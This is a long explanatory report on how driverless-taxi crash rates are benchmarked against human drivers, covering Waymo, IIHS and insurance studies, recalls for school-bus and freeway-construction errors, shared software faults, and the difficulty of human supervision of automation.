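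### Matching place and time

Crash rates differ so much between places that a national average is a poor benchmark for a fleet in a few cities. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 crashed vehicles per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The company builds its benchmarks from police records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways.

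Streets within a city differ too. Chen and colleagues, whose method Waymo adopted in October 2024, divide a city into small areas and weight the human crash rate in each by the share of the fleet's miles driven there:

$$\text{weighted benchmark} = \sum_i (\text{share of fleet miles in area } i) \times (\text{human crash rate in area } i)$$

Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If a driverless taxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same split would have a rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet rate of 3.5 crashes per million miles is 25% higher than the first human rate and 27% lower than the second. The second comparison is fairer because it adjusts the human rate to match where the taxis drive.

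The same method would work for hours of the day if anyone knew how many miles people drive in each area at each hour. Police reports give the time of a crash, but the state mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low for a fleet that does more of its driving at night than people do, and too high for one that drives mostly in daytime. The benchmark partly accounts for weather because its human drivers had the same local climate, but none of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in it.

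The human and driverless crash data can also come from different years. The data files that Waymo released in September 2025 cover driving from September 2020 to June 2025 but, judging by their names, use a human benchmark from 2022. The national death rate fell over much of that period. If injury crashes also became rarer, a 2022 benchmark slightly overstates the human crash rate in later years, which makes the driverless cars look better by comparison. IIHS avoided this problem by comparing driverless crashes with human crashes from the same years.

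### Which human driver?

Most published comparisons are between the driverless fleet and everyone who drives in the area. This is relevant to the policy question of whether there would be fewer crashes if the fleet did some of the driving that people do now. Waymo calls this a comparison with the status quo, and researchers have usually judged safety equipment such as automatic emergency braking the same way.

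Waymo tests whether its system drives better than a careful person by using the attentive-driver model described earlier, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". A crash rate can't readily be calculated for this model because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the right part of the road, and a driver may go in and out of that state several times in one trip. The model is a demanding test of reactions once danger has arisen, but it is less useful for estimating how often a careful driver would have avoided the situation altogether.

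A third benchmark is people who drive new cars. Driverless taxis are fairly new, while the human average includes old cars with weaker brakes and fewer safety features, so part of a fleet's advantage could come from the car and not the driver. Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which had fewer claims than the human average. This comes closer to comparing the software with a person driving a similar car, though people who buy new cars may also be more careful than those who don't. Insurance claims are also useful because they don't depend on anyone calling the police.

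Driverless taxis most directly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so those drivers would be the natural benchmark for a city deciding whether to license a fleet. According to Waymo, however, there are no public data on their crashes and miles that would allow the comparison.

### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive for a long time without causing one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to rule this out. For human drivers, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

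Suppose a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile and it drives *n* miles. It should expect *rn* deaths. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of having none at all is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rn}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than people, *n* must be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

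$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \text{ per 100 million miles}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The required distance is shortest if no one dies. If one person dies, the 3.0 becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the fleet is better than people takes many more miles. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 6 billion miles, we would expect about 65 deaths with human drivers and about 52 with the fleet. A fleet no better than people would have 52 or fewer deaths about one time in 20, so the difference only starts to be distinguishable from luck at roughly that distance.

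Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles, so the cars' safety could not be proved on the road before they went on sale. Commercial service has since added miles much faster than testing did. Waymo reached 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, but still says it has too few to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The strongest evidence about deaths can come only after the cars have been in public use for years. The national rate of 1.09 is a rough guide for a city fleet, because it covers every kind of road and counts people killed, not vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

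Comparing the rates of more common outcomes takes far fewer miles, because the required distance is inversely proportional to the rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an Engineering.com article, lists the other rates for human drivers that RAND used, and the same formula gives the distance for each.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a single event to show a rate no worse |
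|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

No large fleet avoids injuries entirely, so analysts compare its number of injury crashes with the number they would expect from human drivers over the same distance. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 40 in 10.6 million miles. A fleet that was no safer than people would have less than a one in a thousand chance of having 20 or fewer over that distance. Large differences can be detected in fewer miles than small ones, so a few tens of millions of miles can show whether a fleet has half as many injury crashes as people, but not whether it has 5% fewer.

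Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers comes from the group with fewer miles. The gap between the fleet's mileage and the trillions of miles Americans drive each year therefore matters much less than it seems. Waymo tested this with its own airbag crashes and found that once the human data exceeded 100 million miles, adding more hardly changed the margin of error. Extra miles can make a result more precise, but they can't correct for measuring the fleet against the wrong streets or in the wrong unit.

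### Old miles and new software

The RAND calculation assumes that the fleet's death rate stays constant, but companies keep changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, just as researchers often pool several manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. Splitting the record by release would leave too few miles for each to detect much. Because the fleet has grown quickly, recent miles make up most of the total.

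Pooling can still hide a bad update. Imagine that a fleet has driven 200 million miles with 0.7 injury crashes per million, and then a new release triples the rate to 2.1 over the next 10 million miles. The pooled rate is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.7 + 10 \times 2.1}{210} \approx 0.77$$

The pooled crash rate barely changes, although every passenger now faces three times the earlier risk. That rate covers all the fleet's driving so far, so it is useful for judging whether the fleet has reduced crashes overall, but it is much weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo says it tests each release before deployment, using simulation and other methods, and later uses the crash record to check that process. Until new software has driven enough miles, the public therefore has to rely largely on tests that the company runs and judges itself.

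## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers in the cities and on the kinds of road where the company has driven enough to measure. Waymo's own figures and a study by the insurers' research body IIHS both show this, though the size of the difference in San Francisco varies between them. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough to show the same for deaths, and other companies publish too little data for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

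### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Multiplying each rate by the distance gives the number of crashes:

$$0.67 \times 271.3 \approx 182 \qquad\qquad 3.77 \times 271.3 \approx 1{,}023$$

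So human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 841 more injury crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. With a count of three, Waymo's true average over that distance could be as high as about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than 58. The count may rise, though, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only if the police report records a serious injury or a death, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time.

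The reduction has held steady as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported it again at 220 million. About 100 million of the 271 million miles were driven in the first half of 2026. If the injury crash rate had doubled over those miles, the overall reduction would have fallen to about 75%. So there is no sign that newer software or a larger service has made the cars much more dangerous, although a brief problem in one release could be hidden in the total.

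### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type. The list leaves out a few types, so the rows don't add up to the totals above.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
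| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (another collision came first) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Junctions account for nearly half of the total reduction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, had already found the largest gain there, over 56.7 million miles. The gain is much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, which make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those expected from human drivers.

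*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the IIHS study, separates crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind, which a driver has little control over. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, but that figure is based on only 13 crashes, and the true difference could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher.

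IIHS figures suggest that other drivers run into Waymo's cars less often than they run into each other. This is evidence against the concern that Waymo's cars often brake so abruptly that they get hit from behind.

Jang found a similar imbalance across all the companies that report to the federal government. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them. The estimate was similar without Waymo, though much less certain. Jang also found that the share of crashes involving turns across oncoming traffic was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The cars may handle these turns well or make fewer of them, since the share doesn't account for how often they turn this way.

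*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in 12 more, someone crashed into a moving Waymo.

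However, Waymo writes these reports, which probably affects how they read. Jang used a language model to judge from such descriptions whether the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, then compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A human reader may be harder to mislead, but would still be relying on one side's account.

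When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, it was usually by stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't ready for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past, but a fifth swerved around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's published comparison excludes crashes like this one because it leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touched its car.

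### How robust is the IIHS result?

Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage but not its human benchmarks. They took driverless crashes from federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024, and human crashes from police records in Arizona, California and Texas. Removing duplicates from the 1,692 federal reports left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They dropped two more with unusable descriptions and read the remaining 736 to decide whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They accepted a decision if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and settled the rest by discussion.

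Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736. The researchers kept 64 of these and set aside the other 308. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than the human drivers did, but adjusting for this barely changes the result. Human drivers covering the same miles as Waymo in each of the four cities would have had about 192 crashes, so Waymo had 67% fewer.

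The result depends much more on which crashes the researchers counted. Of the 64 they counted, they were confident that a person would have reported 25, and they marked the other 39 "maybe". Counting only the 25 would give Waymo 87% fewer crashes than people. For Waymo to have been no safer than people, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude 128 of the 308 crashes they left out. Some mistakes are likely, since federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes, across all companies, that the researchers judged a person wouldn't have reported. If that share applies to Waymo, and all of those crashes should have been counted, Waymo would have had about 113 crashes, which is still 41% fewer than the 192 for people. The exact size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but the screening is unlikely to explain all of it.

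### Why the San Francisco figures differ

The two sources differ more by city than overall. Each cell gives Waymo's crashes per million miles, followed by the human rate.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes | IIHS: injury crashes | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 v. 1.95 (71% lower) | 0.25 v. 1.36 (82% lower) | 1.10 v. 4.63 (76% lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 v. 6.71 (90% lower) | 0.31 v. 1.28 (76% lower) | 1.56 v. 2.40 (35% lower) |
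| Los Angeles | 0.86 v. 2.49 (65% lower) | 0.39 v. 1.75 (78% lower) | 1.16 v. 4.01 (71% lower) |
| Austin | 0.52 v. 3.25 (84% lower) | 0 v. 1.44 | 3.60 v. 3.48 (4% higher) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 v. 6.44 (87% lower) | not studied | not studied |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is very weak evidence because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance.

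In San Francisco, Waymo's 90% figure is for injury crashes, while the IIHS study's 35% is for all crashes that a person would report. The IIHS figure for injury crashes alone is 76%, so most of the gap comes from counting different kinds of crashes.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's human crash rate of 6.71 includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it the rate would be about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS rate of 1.28. Teoh and colleagues used the entire urbanized area around San Francisco, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mostly in the city. Waymo weights the human rate towards the streets where its cars drive, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. That is the better match in principle, but it's hard to tell whether geography explains a threefold difference. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have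 more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, while in the IIHS data they have slightly fewer. Waymo built the benchmark that gives it its best result, so an independent check of that number would be useful.

The human rate for all crashes in San Francisco may also be too low. More than half of the crashes in the police data there injured someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix, probably because California police record fewer minor crashes. Arizona's reporting threshold was also lower, at $300 of damage instead of $1,000. Official estimates of the miles people drove around San Francisco also rose by 29% in 2024, the year Waymo did most of its driving there. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting. If human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's crash rate for 2024 would have been 46% below the human rate instead of 31%. In Phoenix,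 estimated human mileage fell, which made human drivers look worse.

Finally, Waymo had only 25 reportable crashes in San Francisco during the study, so few that chance alone could have produced the 35% estimate if the true figure were anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

Swiss Re's study, done with Waymo, counted the insurance claims that other people made against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles, which provides a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a crash description. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These numbers were 88% and 92% lower than for human-driven cars in the same areas, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

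A driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo will normally have no claim against it, so claims are a better measure than crash counts of the harm Waymo is responsible for. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes and points to the Swiss Re studies instead.

The same study found that Waymo's cars also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so driving a newer car seems to explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. This helps to answer a common criticism, reported by Infobae. Some critics think comparing Waymo's sensor-laden cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo says that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so the braking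 would prevent only about an eighth of the total.

Two injury claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Drivers of newer cars would be expected to have about 20, and the true reduction could be as low as 64%. An earlier Swiss Re study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

### The effect of empty cars

Jang's finding that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity is about how often a crash hurts someone, not how often the cars crash. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars lower the rate of injury crashes. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and six of those caused an injury or had an outcome the reports left unclear. The same was true of 15 of the 33 crashes with someone inside. If it had been true of the same share of empty-car crashes, the total would have been about 29 instead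 of 21. Raising Waymo's 182 injury crashes by the same proportion gives about 252, which is still 75% fewer than the 1,023 expected from human drivers. Waymo's rate of airbag crashes, which doesn't depend on having anyone inside, is also 82% below the human rate.

Empty driving also adds to the number of crashes per passenger journey. Nobody has published the share of Waymo's miles that are empty, but about half of its reportable crashes involved empty cars. If half its miles were empty too, Waymo would drive two miles for each mile with a passenger, and it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles, 64% below the benchmark for people driving themselves. Human taxis also drive without passengers, so a comparison with them would be more favourable to Waymo. Waymo would cause more injury crashes than it prevented only if it drove more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile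 it replaced.

### Deaths and severe crashes

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in the Phoenix area ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off.

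The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. According to police quoted in CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, an SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo says that its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour, and that he struck its left rear. Police were still investigating. Dallas isn't one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison, so this death won't appear there unless the company adds the city.

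On these accounts, a person made the first mistake in all three cases, and the same is true of some recent crashes with severe injuries. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a July crash in Los Angeles, in which a car struck a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the oncoming lane and hit a Waymo. Wong's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026) reports a November crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries. Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi* reports that in this crash an SUV ran into two Waymos waiting at a light, and cites Waymo's estimate that the SUV was travelling at about 80 mph in a 35 mph zone.

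Waymo's cars sometimes hit people. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) notes that a human driver would be expected to take extra care near a school, especially with an SUV blocking the view, so the question is whether the car was careful enough before it saw the child, as well as whether it braked quickly afterward.

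A rough calculation shows why the death count can't yet settle anything. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles:

$$\frac{4{,}895}{222 \text{ billion miles}} \times 271.3 \text{ million miles} \approx 6$$

Waymo's cars had been in two known fatal crashes by June 2026, where human drivers would have been in about six. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck. The estimate of six is also approximate, because the human data don't quite match Waymo's cities and years.

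Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less surprising, because software that obeys the speed limit won't repeat a speeding driver's crash. The second is more impressive, but it depends on how realistically the company's simulation represents the road and the other driver.

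### What critics say about the record

Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards like Waymo's can serve as public relations, according to Infobae. He says they play down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo replies that it publishes its underlying data and methods so anyone can reproduce the results, and that its injury figures include every reported crash in which something touched its car, regardless of fault. This addresses the concern that Waymo might hide crashes, but not Koopman's main point. A car may block a fire engine, pass a stopped school bus or misread roadworks many times before anyone is hurt, and a crash rate would not include those incidents.

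Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that critics want more independent evaluation because so much of the data comes from the company. The IIHS study partly meets that request, but it still relied on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

The comparisons are limited because they exclude freeways and none of the five areas gets much snow. Even on ordinary streets, Waymo's driving and human driving aren't perfectly matched. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Human drivers may look worse partly because they do more of their driving on fast roads. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones,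 which suggests its cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher.

The cars' safety record also reflects help from remote workers. Waymo says this help has been part of the design from the start and that an independent audit found it consistent with industry practice. But the record doesn't show how the cars would perform if those workers were slow to answer or unavailable.

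The benchmark is an average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". But Waymo's injury crash rate is far below the benchmark. A driver with half the benchmark rate would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 64% lower than that. To match Waymo, a careful driver would need a rate less than a fifth of the average.

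### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese operators

Waymo's results may not hold for other companies. Cruise, which General Motors owned, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a person might have reported, and Teoh and colleagues thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in nine of them. They thought the same of Waymo's cars in 10 of 64 crashes. The difference is too small to prove much, and Cruise's mileage isn't available in enough detail to compare the two companies' crash rates.

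Even less is known about Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. Federal reports for 2021 to 2024 include 53 Zoox crashes that met the researchers' criteria, and the researchers judged that a human driver might have reported 10 of them. All 10 happened with a person supervising the car, so they don't show how the cars perform unsupervised.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system in cars that people own. In late 2025, Tesla claimed that drivers using it went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. That would be 86% fewer collisions per mile, which is similar to Waymo's result, but Tesla's figure measures the software together with a driver who is supposed to prevent its mistakes. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and they drive newer cars than average. Tesla reports fewer collisions than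 average for its cars even when people drive them without the system, so some of the difference must come from the cars, their owners or the roads they use.

The other is Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat who could stop the car. Tesla had the crash descriptions withheld from the public versions of its early reports to NHTSA, so researchers can't study them as IIHS studied Waymo's. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Without that figure for Tesla, the federal reports can show that a Tesla robotaxi crashed, but not whether the service is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

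Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. The American reporting order doesn't cover their crashes there, and China has no comparable public file of individual crashes. The companies describe their services as safe, but outsiders can't check this the way they can for Waymo.

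## What new errors do machines make, and does human supervision catch them?

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't include dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross the road. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta, though the company reported no collisions.

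### The school-bus violations

The federal investigation began in October 2025 with one Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the car drove around a stopped school bus and past its extended stop arm, close to students who were getting off. At the time, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

These errors were easier to find in Austin, where every school bus has cameras that film illegal passing. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14.

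NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for why its cars passed stopped school buses. The company programs its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. People pass school buses because they are impatient or not looking, but hardly ever to get out of the bus's way.

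Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and began installing a correction on November 5. That day, the company wrote to the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district's reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), reported five violations since that letter. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The correction didn't reach the last car until November 17, so these five violations are weak evidence that the correction had failed. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours every morning and afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

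Violations continued after every car had the new software. School Transportation News reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses in early December for a four-hour test in a car park. On December 10, Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, covering the update it had already installed. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the district's total to 24. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

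Waymo may have fixed only one of several faults. It linked 12 citations to the September change, but Austin alone had recorded 19 by then, and Atlanta's count starts before the faulty release.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo had updated every car. The agency doesn't give a total, but if it includes Austin's first 19 incidents, at least 20 must have happened after that date. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, so its later changes may have worked.

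People also pass school buses illegally, and far more often in total. Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations Austin's school police had issued, or about a third of 1%. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo's chief safety officer responded in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers". Whether he is right depends on whether Waymo's cars made up more than a third of 1% of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin, and nobody has published that share.

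Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school police, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers by whether they repeat an offense. About 98% of the people who received a ticket in the first half of the school year did not get another. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it treats the whole fleet as one driver, and the fleet meets far more buses than any commuter does. But a ticket may make a person drive more carefully the next day, whereas a driverless car will repeat its mistake until engineers change the software.

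### Closed freeways and a trapped pedestrian

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo attributes this to software that didn't recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

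In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The DMV said that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo has also suspended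 freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo says the incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. That is only mildly reassuring, because road crews rely on drivers to stay out of closed lanes and may have little protection from a vehicle that enters one.

The Cruise case shows how a machine can make a crash worse. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

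Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher frequency, such events would add only 0.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's human benchmark. The cars could therefore have an excellent overall injury rate despite this fault.

### One fault, thousands of cars

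These incidents involved shared failure, in which every copy of a system can repeat the same error because they all run the same software. Suppose 3,000 human drivers come to an unfamiliar road layout, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it. On average, three will misread it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than ten do is about 3 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 3,000 driverless cars run the same software, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes them all misread the layout. The average number of mistakes is still three, but there is a 99.9% chance that no car makes the mistake and a 0.1% chance that all 3,000 do. We can't learn much about how bad such a fault would be from a long record without one.

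Real faults are usually less extreme because they appear only in certain circumstances. All 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall had the fault, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to it. Errors can still cluster when many cars meet the same circumstances, as on May 18, when seven cars entered closed freeway lanes.

Shared software also lets a company correct its whole fleet with one update. Waymo installed its school-bus update across the fleet in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. A company can also withdraw its cars while it works on a problem. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a fault that, on faster roads, could make Waymo's cars slow down but not stop for a flooded lane.

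But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, which is how the school-bus problem reached most of the fleet in September 2025. A correction also helps only if engineers have understood the cause. In both the school-bus and the freeway cases, Waymo updated all its cars, but the incidents continued.

### Why people are poor supervisors

Having a person watch the machine and step in when it makes a mistake is harder than it sounds. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator then has to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs.

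People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person can't maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over from the system requires practice and knowledge of what the process has just been doing, and an operator who seldom takes control loses both. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they face the hardest work when they are out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

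Automation complacency is the decline in a supervisor's attention when a machine usually performs well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system looked for engine malfunctions and corrected them. The volunteers were supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low.

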